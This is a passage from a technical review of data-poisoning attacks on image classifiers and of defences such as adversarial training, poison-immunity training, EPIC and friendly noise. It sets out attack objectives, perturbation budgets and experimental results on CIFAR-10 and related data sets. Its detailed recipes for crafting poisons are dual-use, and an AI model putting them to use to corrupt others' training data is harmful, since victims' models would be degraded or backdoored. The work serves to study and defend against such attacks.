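The attacks that adversarial training defeated in the 2021 experiments were mostly designed to work against ordinary training. An attacker who expects adversarial training can exploit three gaps in the upper bound on clean risk, and researchers have built attacks on each. The bound can fail if the attacker has a larger budget than the defender, it does not cover a model's resistance to evasion, and it is of little use if the adversarial risk on the poisoned data stays high. The attacks on these gaps leave the labels unchanged, and in most of the experiments they perturb the whole training set. Targeted attacks that anticipate adversarial training raise different problems, which the next section covers.

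### Noise optimised against adversarial training

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, began with the failure of error-minimising noise, which makes images so easy to fit that a network learns little else from them. When they trained a network adversarially on such images, the loss no longer fell as it did in ordinary training. As the trainer's budget grew, the loss curve eventually coincided with the curve for clean images. Fu and colleagues therefore put a simulated adversarial trainer inside the attacker's optimisation:

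$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|p\|\le\epsilon_{\text{att}}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{def}}}\;L(\theta,\,x+p+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The average is over the training images. The innermost perturbation $\delta$ is what an adversarial trainer with budget $\epsilon_{\text{def}}$ would add. The poison $p$, with budget $\epsilon_{\text{att}}$, keeps the loss low even after the trainer adds the worst-case $\delta$. The attacker trains a network with parameters $\theta$ as part of this optimization, then uses it to compute the final poison. The attacker uses PGD for both inner problems.

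Fu and colleagues also averaged the loss over random image transformations, because trainers routinely transform their images and the poison was fragile without this step. In one test, models adversarially trained at 4/255 reached 89.41% accuracy when the poison was made without the averaging and 48.16% when it was made with it.

The attacker's budget has to exceed the simulated trainer's. If $\epsilon_{\text{att}}\le\epsilon_{\text{def}}$, the trainer can cancel any poison $p$ by choosing $\delta=-p$, which restores the original image. The worst-case loss on the poisoned image is then at least the loss on the original, so the attacker cannot make the image easier to fit. The upper bound relies on the same symmetry between $p$ and $-p$.

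The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent. The attacker's budget is 8/255 throughout, and the trainer's budget varies by column.

| Training data | Standard | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 94.66 | 93.74 | 92.37 | 90.90 | 89.51 |
| Error-minimising | 13.20 | 22.08 | 71.43 | 87.71 | 88.62 |
| Robust noise, built for 2/255 | 20.60 | 22.60 | 25.41 | 46.18 | 75.14 |
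| Robust noise, built for 4/255 | 27.09 | 28.21 | 30.69 | 35.80 | 48.16 |

When the trainer uses adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 4/255, noise built for that budget lowers accuracy by 41 points, while ordinary error-minimising noise lowers it by less than one. Poison built to withstand stronger adversarial training is somewhat less effective against standard training. The attack also worked with more classes, reducing accuracy at 4/255 from 64.50% to 27.10% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.62% to 41.66% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Poison computed with ResNet-18 harmed most other architectures, but DenseNet-121 still reached 81.48% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.27% on clean data.

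In all these experiments the attacker had at least twice the trainer's budget, so the original images could lie outside the neighbourhoods on which the defender trained. In the doctoral thesis *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wen (2024) objects that adversarial training's failure is unsurprising under those conditions. When Wen gave both sides a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 84.21% with Fu and colleagues' poison and 84.88% with clean data. A variant described in *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) trains the noise against random perturbations instead of adversarial ones, and later tests found that its effect also depended on the two budgets. A defender can therefore counter this kind of noise by training with a large enough budget.

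### Reinforced features and the loss of robustness

People usually choose adversarial training to make a model withstand evasion. A poisoner can target that robustness instead of clean accuracy. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) call this a stability attack, in which the attacker tries to maximise the trained model's adversarial risk on the original distribution. Solving this directly is impractical, so they use the reinforcing perturbation from their earlier work, which makes each image's correct class easier for a fixed network to recognise.

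The two-class Gaussian example from the last section shows why this works. The reinforcing attack raised the mean of each non-robust feature from 0.01 to 0.03, and adversarial training with the same budget of 0.02 almost exactly restored the classifier that standard training produces on clean data. It restores that classifier exactly if the poisoner also reinforces the robust feature.

That classifier is more accurate on clean data than one that uses only the robust feature (92.1% against 84.1%), but it is fragile. If an evader can shift each test feature by 0.02, its accuracy falls to 49.4%, while the robust classifier's falls only to 83.6%.

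Tao and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with both budgets at 8/255. They computed the poison with a network adversarially trained at only 2/255, because slightly robust networks produced the most harmful perturbations. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of diverse attacks, to measure robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test images under an evasion attack.

| Training data | Trainer's budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
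|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Reinforced | 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Reinforced | 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |

The poison lowered robust accuracy by 11.6 points and raised clean accuracy by almost six. A defender who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that the new data had improved the model. Four older poisons left robust accuracy between 44.79% and 47.25%, so the damage is specific to this kind of perturbation. The damage also appeared on three other multiclass data sets. On CIFAR-100, for example, clean accuracy rose from 56.15% to 62.22% while robust accuracy fell from 24.30% to 18.74%.

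A larger defence budget helps. In the Gaussian example, an opponent with a budget of 0.03 can lower the reinforced non-robust features from 0.03 to zero, so the classifier does not learn to rely on them. More generally, the defence in this model needs a budget of ε + η, where η is the mean of the non-robust features in clean data. Tao and colleagues prove that any smaller budget leaves the classifier dependent on those features.

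For arbitrary data, an adversarial training budget of 2ε is sufficient if training achieves low loss. The poisoned image and an evader's test image are each within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart. A model with low loss everywhere within 2ε of the poisoned images therefore resists evasion around the originals, but that low loss becomes harder to achieve as the neighbourhoods grow.

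On CIFAR-10, the best budgets were between 1.5 and 1.75 times the attacker's. Training with a budget of 14/255 fully restored robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was about eight points lower than with 8/255 on the same poisoned data and two points lower than with 8/255 on clean data. Two variants of adversarial training gave similar results. Smoothing the images was less effective, giving a robust accuracy of 40.07%. Tao and colleagues add that finding a suitable budget takes a long time because each candidate requires another adversarial training run.

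Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, reported a more extreme result on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy above 90% on the training data and below 1% on test data. Wen places this attack among those that give the poisoner at least twice the trainer's budget. When Wen trained on the attack's poison at equal budgets, clean accuracy was 86.76%, slightly higher than after training on clean data. This figure doesn't show how much robustness the model lost, and the stability attack is a reason not to infer robustness from clean accuracy.

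### Entangled features

Adversarial training can also lose clean accuracy when the attacker and defender have equal perturbation budgets. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, with both budgets limited to 8/255. Their poison reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy by 13.31 points, about as much as discarding 83% of the training data would. Wen's thesis, which includes the work, reports accuracies of 84.88% after training on clean data and 71.57% after training on poisoned data.

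The attack works on internal features. It runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains a reference network adversarially, with a budget of 4/255, so that its internal features resemble those the victim's network will learn.
2. For each class $y$, the attacker averages the features of its clean images in the network's second-to-last layer. This average, $\mu_y$, is the centre of the class.
3. The attacker perturbs each training image within its budget and moves its features either away from the centre of its own class (the "push" version) or towards the centre of the nearest other class (the "pull" version). The labels do not change.

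With $\phi$ for the layers that compute the features and $y'$ for the nearest other class, the two versions solve

$$\text{push:}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\mu_y\|_2\qquad\qquad\text{pull:}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|_2$$

Images of different classes end up with overlapping, or entangled, features. Wen compares this to the older tactic of label flipping, in which a poisoner might mark pictures of cats as dogs. Here the poisoner instead gives pictures of dogs some of the internal features of cats, so the label "dog" still looks correct to a human. The push version caused the 13.31-point drop in accuracy, and the pull version was almost as harmful, reducing accuracy to 72.99%. When Wen reversed the push objective, so that images moved closer to their own class's centre, accuracy rose to 88.72%.

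The number of classes matters because the attack depends on how the classes lie relative to one another. If there are only two, an image can only become entangled with the other class. With ten classes, the push version doesn't specify which class an image should move towards, but the pull version requires the attacker to choose one of the other nine for every image. Wen uses the nearest class and notes that the choice may affect the result. The attack as a whole is error-generic, because different images move towards different classes and the attacker isn't aiming for any particular confusion.

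The experiments support a weak link between the attack's damage and the number of classes. Accuracy fell from 59.50% to 47.29% on CIFAR-100 and from 51.95% to 41.32% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Both lost about a fifth of their clean accuracy, compared with about a sixth on CIFAR-10. Wen also tried a simpler poison that maximises the ordinary classification loss of the same reference network. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 72.86%, so the feature-based objective added only 1.3 points of damage. The difference was 3.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.2 on TinyImageNet. Much of the attack's strength, especially with few classes, therefore seems to come from raising the loss of a robust reference network, which both objectives do.

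A larger defence budget does not solve the problem here. The table gives Wen's accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Attacker's budget | Trainer at 4/255 | Trainer at 8/255 | Trainer at 16/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No poison | 90.31 | 84.88 | 73.78 |
| 4/255 | 84.37 | 79.25 | 69.35 |
| 8/255 | 75.39 | 71.57 | 63.73 |
| 16/255 | 50.27 | 60.29 | 53.03 |

Against poison at 8/255, a trainer who doubles the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 loses another eight points of accuracy. Accuracy at 16/255 is still ten points lower than with clean data at the same budget. Stopping the training early would not help, because accuracy rises steadily throughout and ends at a lower level. The common data augmentations that Wen combined with adversarial training did not help either. The best result was 71.88%, with random noise, and converting the images to greyscale lowered accuracy.

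### Why the upper bound still holds

The entangled-features attack meets the conditions of the upper bound, because it moves each image by at most ε, keeps the labels, and faces a defender with an equal budget. The clean risk is therefore still no higher than the adversarial risk on the poisoned data. Wen explains the damage by saying that the proof assumes adversarial training can make the adversarial risk low. The proof doesn't need this assumption, since the inequality holds for every classifier, but a defender who relies on the inequality to expect a good classifier does. In Wen's experiment, the adversarial risk stayed higher on poisoned data than on clean data, so the bound permitted a high clean risk.

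Fu and colleagues' inequality applies the same fact to one image at a time. When the poisoning and adversarial training budgets are equal, the worst-case loss on a poisoned image cannot be lower than the loss on the original. This prevents an attacker from making poisoned images too easy to fit, but not from making them too hard.

The bound was loose enough to allow this even before anyone poisoned the data. The clean-data model in Tao and colleagues' table misclassifies 17.8% of unaltered test images and at least 53% of images under attack. The bound therefore guarantees only that the model's clean error is no more than some figure of at least 53%, and the clean error after Wen's attack was 28.4%. The guarantee for CIFAR-10 was always much weaker than the accuracies researchers observed, which depended on the particular poisons they tried.

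One can also ask how high an attacker could push the adversarial risk. Every image that the trainer considers is within ε of a poisoned image, and so within 2ε of an original. For any classifier $f$ this gives

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;\mathcal{R}^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}})\;\le\;\mathcal{R}^{2\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f,\mathcal{D})$$

where the superscript is the budget. If some network had low risk on the original CIFAR-10 images under changes of 16/255, then it would also have low adversarial risk on any poisoned version within 8/255, and a training algorithm that found the best classifier would be safe. Today's difficulty is that training at 16/255 gives poor classifiers. Wen's reached only 73.78% on clean images after training on clean data, before any evader had touched the test set. Poison at 8/255 exploits the lack of robustness at twice that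 distance, so better methods of adversarial training would narrow the attacker's room as well.

### Later tests and the defenders' replies

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes the entangled-features attack as a challenge to the earlier consensus that adversarial training with a sufficient budget makes poison nearly harmless. In 2026 Zhu and colleagues tested the attack alongside the robust noises, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and an attacker's budget of 8/255. The entries are clean accuracies in per cent.

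| Training data | Standard | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Robust noise (Fu and colleagues) | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| Stable noise | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
| Entangled features | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |

Both noises are powerful when the defender's training budget is at most half the attacker's, and nearly harmless when it is three quarters or more. Entangled features, by contrast, do more damage under adversarial training. They lower accuracy by 9.4 points when the victim trains adversarially at 8/255, somewhat less than Wen had found, but by only 2.5 points under standard training. A defender should therefore raise the budget if the attack uses either noise, and lower it or abandon adversarial training if the attack uses entangled features, but the defender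 doesn't know which attack was used.

The defender benefits from acting after the attacker. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* points out that people cannot amend perturbed images once they have published them. A trainer can try several budgets and keep the best model, provided that some trustworthy clean images are available for comparison. With the budgets in the table, this would recover about 86% accuracy on the robust noise, 87% on the stable noise and 92% on entangled features. The comparison would also have to include robust accuracy, because a stability attack makes the damaged model look better on clean images.

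Wen proposes hybrid poisons, which combine perturbations aimed at standard training with perturbations aimed at adversarial training, and reports that they remain effective when the defender is free to choose the budget. Zhu and colleagues' MI-UE attack, which separates the classes in feature space instead of mixing them, also does damage at every budget they tried. At 8/255 it leaves accuracy about five points lower than entangled features do, so entanglement is not the only way to harm an adversarially trained network at equal budgets.

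Some other defences have worked better. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, ISS, which uses JPEG compression, gave 81% to 83% accuracy on the robust noise, the stable noise and MI-UE. AVA gave 86% to 88%, compared with 89.15% on clean data. But UEraser, which relies on strong image transformations, gave only about 70% on the same three poisons, and a defence based on projecting the images gave less than 30%. These tests did not include entangled features. The 2025 survey mentions that small changes to the weights of a network trained on unlearnable data can restore its performance.

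All of this assumes an attacker who controls the entire training set. When Fu and colleagues left a random fifth of the images clean and trained at 4/255, accuracy was 88.09%, compared with 48.16% when they poisoned everything. At 2/255 it was 82.98%, about the same as training on the clean fifth alone, so the poisoned images contributed nothing but did little harm. The stability attack also had little effect when Tao and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the data. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 50.56%, compared with 50.63% with no poison.

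Poisoning with entangled features remained more effective. Poisoning a fifth of the images lowered accuracy from 84.88% to 81.41%, whereas discarding those images would have lowered it only to 83.66%. When 40% or 60% of the images were poisoned, discarding them would have raised accuracy by about three percentage points. At 80% the difference disappeared because too few clean images remained to train a much better model.

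## What changes when training simulates a poisoner instead of an evader?

The upper bound on clean risk limits average error, so it cannot rule out an attack on a single image. Misclassifying one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images requires raising the clean error by only 0.01 percentage points. Such an attacker also doesn't need to alter the whole training set. Experiments on targeted poisoning usually let the attacker alter 1% of the images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains.

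Standard adversarial training also simulates the wrong opponent for targeted poisoning. The evader in its inner problem raises the loss on the image it perturbs, whereas a targeted poisoner perturbs one set of images to change the prediction for a different, unaltered image. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) still attacked the model during training but replaced the evader with a poisoner. This report calls their method poison-immunity training, and later papers list it as adversarial poisoning (AP).

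### The attacker's problem

Let $x_t$ be the target, a test image with correct label $y_t$, and let $y_{\text{adv}}$ be the wrong class that the attacker wants for it. In the usual form of the attack, which is both targeted and error-specific, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\big(\hat\theta(\delta),\,x_t,\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

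The sum covers the whole training set, and $\delta_i$ is zero for every image outside the attacker's share. The labels $y_i$ do not change. This is the nested problem from the first section, except that the attacker measures success on one image with a false label instead of on a validation set. Solving it directly takes just as much computation.

Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, avoided this by matching gradients. Their attack was the first to cause targeted misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on a full-sized, poisoned ImageNet. The reasoning starts from a single training step. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the target's loss under the false label, and $g_p$ for the average gradient of the loss on the poisoned images under their own labels. Both are gradients with respect to the network's parameters, not the pixels. A training step of size $\eta$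 on the poisons changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_p$, and to a first approximation

$$L(\theta-\eta g_p,\,x_t,\,y_{\text{adv}})\;\approx\;L(\theta,\,x_t,\,y_{\text{adv}})-\eta\, g_t\cdot g_p$$

Let $g_t$ denote the gradient of the loss for classifying the target as the false class, and $g_p$ the gradient of the training loss on the poisons. If the two point in similar directions, each training step that fits the poisons also moves the target towards the false class. The attacker therefore takes a network trained on clean data and perturbs the poisons to minimise $1-\cos(g_t,g_p)$, where the cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The victim then trains a new network from a different random start. The attack works only if the gradients stay aligned during this training, which the attacker cannot observe.

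### A three-class example, and feature collision

Suppose the last layer of a network receives two internal features and gives class A a score of 2.08 times the first feature, class B a score of 2.08 times the second, and class C a score of zero. The target belongs to class A and has features (1, 0). Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives it an 80% probability of A and 10% each of B and C. The attacker wants the network to label it B.

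The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the weights $W$ of such a layer is $(p-e_y)\,\phi(x)^\top$. Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of internal features, $p$ is the list of class probabilities, and $e_y$ is a list with 1 in the label's position and 0 elsewhere. The table applies this formula to one training step on a single image. A negative change in the last column means the step helps the attacker.

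| Training image | Label | Internal features | Cosine with $g_t$ | Change in the target's loss under label B |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary image of B | B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Partly successful poison | B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | −0.43η |
| Fully successful poison | B | (1, 0) | 1 | −1.46η |
| The target with its correct label | A | (1, 0) | −0.81 | +0.24η |

The third row is a feature collision, the attack on internal features mentioned in the first section. In its original form the attacker minimises

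$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

where $\beta$ sets how much visible change the attacker will accept. As the table shows, collided features with a false label produce exactly the last-layer gradient that the attacker needs, so feature collision is an indirect way of matching gradients. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, make this connection for both feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space so that it lies near their centre. A decision boundary that puts all the surrounding poisons in class B then usually puts the target there as well.

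These two attacks suit transfer learning, in which the victim takes a pretrained network, keeps its internal layers fixed and trains only a new last layer. An attacker who has the same network knows $\phi$ exactly. When the victim trains from scratch, $\phi$ changes during training, and the attacker has to match a gradient with millions of entries.

Yang and colleagues searched sets of 500 poisons for the smallest subset with which the attack still succeeded. Gradient matching against a model trained from scratch needed only 8% of the poisons, while Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning needed around 90%. Most images cannot be changed enough within the perturbation budget to imitate a high-dimensional gradient, but matching a few hundred features is much easier. Transfer learning is therefore the harder test for a defence.

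### One batch of poison-immunity training

The defender does not know the target, the false class or which images the attacker has altered. Poison-immunity training draws substitutes for all of these from the training data:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x_p+\delta^*,\,y_p)+L(\theta,\,x_t,\,y_t)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\delta^*\in\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(\hat\theta(\delta),\,x_t,\,\tilde y_t\big)$$

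Here $x_p$ and $x_t$ are training images that play the poison and the target, and $\tilde y_t$ is a false label drawn at random. The average is over these draws. The inner problem is the attacker's, while the outer problem asks for a network that labels both groups correctly in spite of it. Since the exact inner problem again contains a full training run, $\hat\theta(\delta)$, the algorithm replaces it with gradient matching at the current parameters. One batch runs as follows:

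1. Split the batch at random into images to poison and images that serve as targets.
2. Draw false labels for the targets.
3. Hold the parameters fixed and perturb the first group for five steps, so that its gradient aligns with the gradient of the targets under their false labels.
4. Discard the false labels and restore the correct ones.
5. Update the parameters on the perturbed images and the unaltered targets together.

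In the three-class example, step 5 adds the second and fourth rows of the table to the same update. The poison pulls the target towards B, and training on the correctly labelled target counteracts this. The opposing term grows as the poison takes effect. If the target's probabilities shifted to 50% for A and 40% for B, the term would double from 0.24η to 0.48η. Ordinary training also contains correctly labelled images, but it doesn't pair them with poisons aimed at them.

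As with standard adversarial training, the algorithm cannot tell whether the labels it restores in step 4 are really correct.

Random draws cover the possible attacks less thoroughly when there are more classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, which gives 90 pairs of true and false class. If half of its 50,000 training images serve as targets in each pass through the data and the false labels are uniform, each pair comes up about 280 times per pass. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and therefore 39,800 pairs, so with half of its 100,000 images as targets, each pair would come up little more than once. The defence may not need to train on every pair, since the same features distinguish many classes, but a result on ten classes does not show whether this holds for 200.

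### The original tests on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials in each setting, counting an attack as successful if the trained network gave the target the attacker's label. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials without a defence and in none with poison-immunity training. In transfer learning, the defence reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 10%.

In the transfer-learning test, the network with poison immunity had a clean accuracy of 88.64%, compared with 77.80% for standard adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. Some of this difference probably comes from the perturbations each method trains on. An evader looks for the change that most damages the prediction for the perturbed image itself, so fitting those images lowers clean accuracy a lot. The simulated poisoner chooses changes that affect predictions for other images, and these may leave the perturbed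 image fairly easy to classify.

Two filters, which remove suspicious images before training, did better, with 0% attack success and clean accuracy above 91%. But Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisons in the data, which a real defender would not know. A filter that removes too few images can leave the attack intact, and one that removes too many discards useful data. Poison-immunity training needs a perturbation budget but no estimate of how many images are poisonous.

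Because there are more than two classes, the defended network may have mislabelled some targets even though attack success was 0%. If the attacker wants a target from class A to be labelled B, the attack counts as a failure when the network labels it C. A ten-class problem has eight such wrong labels, so a defence that only made the network's errors more random would score well. Clean accuracy of almost 89% makes this unlikely to be the main explanation for the result.

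### What the feature plots show

Geiping and colleagues also plotted the internal features of clean images, poisons and targets. The defended network classifies the poisons by their features, against their given labels. If the attacker has moved an image of B into the region of A, the network classifies it as A, although its training label is B. Because the network has not fitted that label, the region around the target keeps its original class.

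The upper bound, by contrast, is useful only if the network fits the stated labels of the poisoned images. Here the network gets the poisoned training images wrong and the target right. This is slightly odd for a method that trains on its own simulated poisons with their correct labels, and the plots don't explain it. The attacker's few hundred poisons may have too little influence against thousands of correctly labelled images with similar features. Plots of this kind also compress hundreds of features into two or three dimensions, so they can illustrate a mechanism but are weak evidence for it.

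### Patches

In many backdoor attacks the trigger is a small patch, such as a coloured square in one corner. A patch changes a few pixels completely, so a simulated poisoner that changes every pixel slightly does not imitate these attacks well. Geiping and colleagues therefore also simulated patches during training, and found that random image patches protected the network better than optimised ones.

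This is the reverse of what usually happens in adversarial training, where searching for the worst case matters and random changes hardly help. A plausible reason is that the attacker fixes the trigger before training starts and does not choose it to be the most damaging patch for the defender's current network. Optimised patches target whatever that network is most sensitive to, so they may resemble one another and leave most possible triggers untouched, while random patches vary far more. Training on many different patches, placed on correctly labelled images of all classes, should make the network less likely to associate any patch with a class.

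### Tests by other researchers

Yang and colleagues (2022) tested poison immunity as a baseline for EPIC, a filter that works during training. EPIC uses loss gradients to pick central images in each class, then assigns every other image to the nearest central one. It drops any central image that has no others assigned to it, on the theory that effective poisons are isolated in gradient space. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) compares poison immunity with a second alternative. This method computes the largest perturbation of each training image that leaves the network's output nearly unchanged, then adds this "friendly" noise to the image along with fresh random noise.

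The table combines the two comparisons, which both use gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 1% poison. Yang and colleagues used 100 poisoned data sets with a budget of 8/255 and trained for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman used 20 data sets with a budget of 16/255 and trained for 80 epochs. The number after "poison immunity" is the share of each batch that the defender poisons. Success and accuracy are in per cent, and times are in hours and minutes.

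| Defence | Success, 8/255 | Accuracy | Time | Success, 16/255 | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 25 | 92.48 | 0:15 | 75 | 93.50 | – |
| Poison immunity, 0.25 | 4 | 91.48 | 1:53 | 15 | 93.27 | 2:39 |
| Poison immunity, 0.5 | 1 | 90.67 | 2:02 | 10 | 92.83 | 3:41 |
| Poison immunity, 0.75 | 0 | 87.97 | 2:26 | 0 | 91.29 | 4:30 |
| Standard adversarial training | – | – | – | 60 | 92.03 | 2:37 |
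| Differentially private training | 2 | 70.34 | 0:16 | 5 | 75.70 | 0:38 |
| Deep k-NN filter | 21 | 91.86 | 2:25 | 75 | 93.72 | 2:55 |
| Activation-clustering filter | 9 | 84.20 | 0:31 | 45 | 87.69 | 1:01 |
| EPIC, 0.1 | 2.7 | 90.92 | 0:22 | 0 | 90.04 | 0:48 |
| Friendly plus random noise | – | – | – | 0 | 91.52 | 0:37 |

The results confirm that poison immunity works against gradient matching, and they come from researchers promoting a rival method. However, the two papers have the same three authors, so the results come from only one independent group. Raising the poisoned share of each batch strengthens the defence but lowers accuracy, with a total loss of 0.2 to 4.5 points.

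Differentially private training limits each example's influence on the gradient and adds noise, so a few hundred poisons can have little effect. It stopped the attack almost as well but lowered accuracy by about 18 to 22 points. Longer training raised its accuracy to 80.71% after 200 epochs, still 14 points below that of an undefended network.

Standard adversarial training left 60% of the attacks successful, which supports simulating a poisoner instead of an evader. But the comparison may be unfair to standard adversarial training, because it probably used a small perturbation budget. Its accuracy was 92.03%, much higher than the roughly 85% that training with a budget of 8/255 gives on CIFAR-10.

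Yang and colleagues also ran the stronger attack, at 16/255, for 40 epochs. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 35%, 10% and 0% at the three settings of poison immunity. For the strongest setting, they report an accuracy of 87.97%, the same as at 8/255. An exact match to two decimal places is suspicious because the poisons were different, and at least one figure may not be a fresh measurement. The 80-epoch figures do not have this problem.

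The only result with many classes comes from Tiny ImageNet. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on four of ten poisoned data sets without a defence and on none with poison immunity at 0.5. With only ten data sets, this is weak evidence of protection. There is stronger evidence that poison immunity reduces accuracy, which fell from 61.80% to 53.54%, a larger drop than on CIFAR-10. EPIC also stopped all ten attacks and kept accuracy at 57.50%.

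### The cost of crafting poisons

In the 40-epoch test, poison immunity took 7.5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. On Tiny ImageNet, it took seven hours instead of one. With batches of 128 images, 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 contain about 15,600 batches, so five crafting steps per batch add up to about 78,000 steps. Each crafting step also takes more computation than a PGD step. PGD computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, while gradient matching computes how the pixels change another gradient, which requires differentiating twice.

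Yang and colleagues accept that poison immunity gives an equally good balance of protection and accuracy, and their main objection is its running time. They left it out of their 200-epoch tests for the same reason. Undefended networks were more vulnerable in those tests, with gradient matching at 8/255 succeeding on 45% of data sets after 200 epochs, compared with 25% after 40. The 80-epoch results give no sign that the protection wears off, but nobody seems to have tested it over a training run of ordinary length.

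### Is the simulated poisoner necessary?

Friendly noise, which doesn't simulate an attacker, gave the same 0% attack success as the strongest setting of poison immunity, with slightly higher accuracy and in about a seventh of the time. Uniform random noise of up to 32/255 per pixel, without any optimisation, also gave 0% success, at 91.61% accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, however, random noise hardly helped against availability poisoning.

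Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman attribute this to the fragility of targeted poisons. To imitate a particular gradient, a poison must lie in a narrow region where the loss changes sharply, so a small displacement moves it out. The size of the noise matters, because smaller random noise failed in the 2021 work by Geiping and colleagues. If large noise is enough, much of poison immunity's protection against gradient matching in from-scratch training may come more from disturbing the images than from disturbing them as a poisoner would.

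The transfer-learning results, by contrast, favour simulating a poisoner. Friendly noise reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope only from 100% to 35%, with 79.35% accuracy, and that of feature collision from 100% to 30%. Poison immunity had reduced Bullseye Polytope to 10%, with 88.64% accuracy. These figures come from separate studies, so the difference in accuracy might partly reflect training details, but a gap of nine points is large. It also fits the finding that most poisons are effective in transfer learning, where the attacker has fewer features to match and the poison can be less precise. Transfer learning is therefore the strongest case for simulating a poisoner, but only the method's inventors have tested it there.

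EPIC did even better in transfer learning, where it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1%, with accuracy at 94.80%. The poisons in that test were limited to perturbations of 8/255 and were somewhat weaker, as the 86% success rate without a defence shows.

### Small samples and uneven targets

Twenty trials are enough to show that a fall from 90% to 0% is real, but too few to measure precisely how safe the defended network is. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail in all 20 trials about 5% of the time. With the 100 data sets that Yang and colleagues used, the same is true of an attack with a 3% success rate. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32% for its true success rate. Twenty data sets are therefore too few to reliably rank defences that scored 0%, 5% and 10%.

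Targets also differ in how easy they are to poison. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes a score based on how consistently a network classifies an image correctly throughout clean training. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker used gradient matching to make the network label planes as birds. The average success rate was 47% for targets with high scores and 91% for targets with lower scores. The network's confidence at the end of training was above 99.8% for both groups and did not predict the difference. A set of 20 targets with many high scores would therefore make any defence look better. Using the same poisoned data sets for every defence avoids part of this problem, but the absolute success rates still depend on which targets are chosen.

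### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who expects poison immunity could craft poisons on a network trained with it, or include the defence in the crafting procedure. Geiping and colleagues report that their method withstood adaptive attacks. One advantage is that its splits and false labels are random, so an attacker who simulates the defence still cannot reproduce the victim's particular run.

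Poison immunity may still be vulnerable to a different kind of attack. The entangled-features attack damaged adversarially trained networks by using a different objective rather than refining the attacks that had failed. An equivalent for targeted poisoning might spread its effect over many more images, or aim for gradients that stay aligned throughout defended training, which would require a lot of computation. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on poison immunity, but researchers have little incentive to break a slow defence that few people use.

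Random components don't make a defence immune. When Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman adapted Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack based on gradient matching, to the noise in their own defence, its success rate against the defended network rose from 21.5% to about 31%. The difference was within the error margins, and the researchers concluded that the adaptation had failed. But with margins of eight or nine points on each figure, it is equally possible that the adaptation made the attack modestly more effective.

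### Comparisons since 2022

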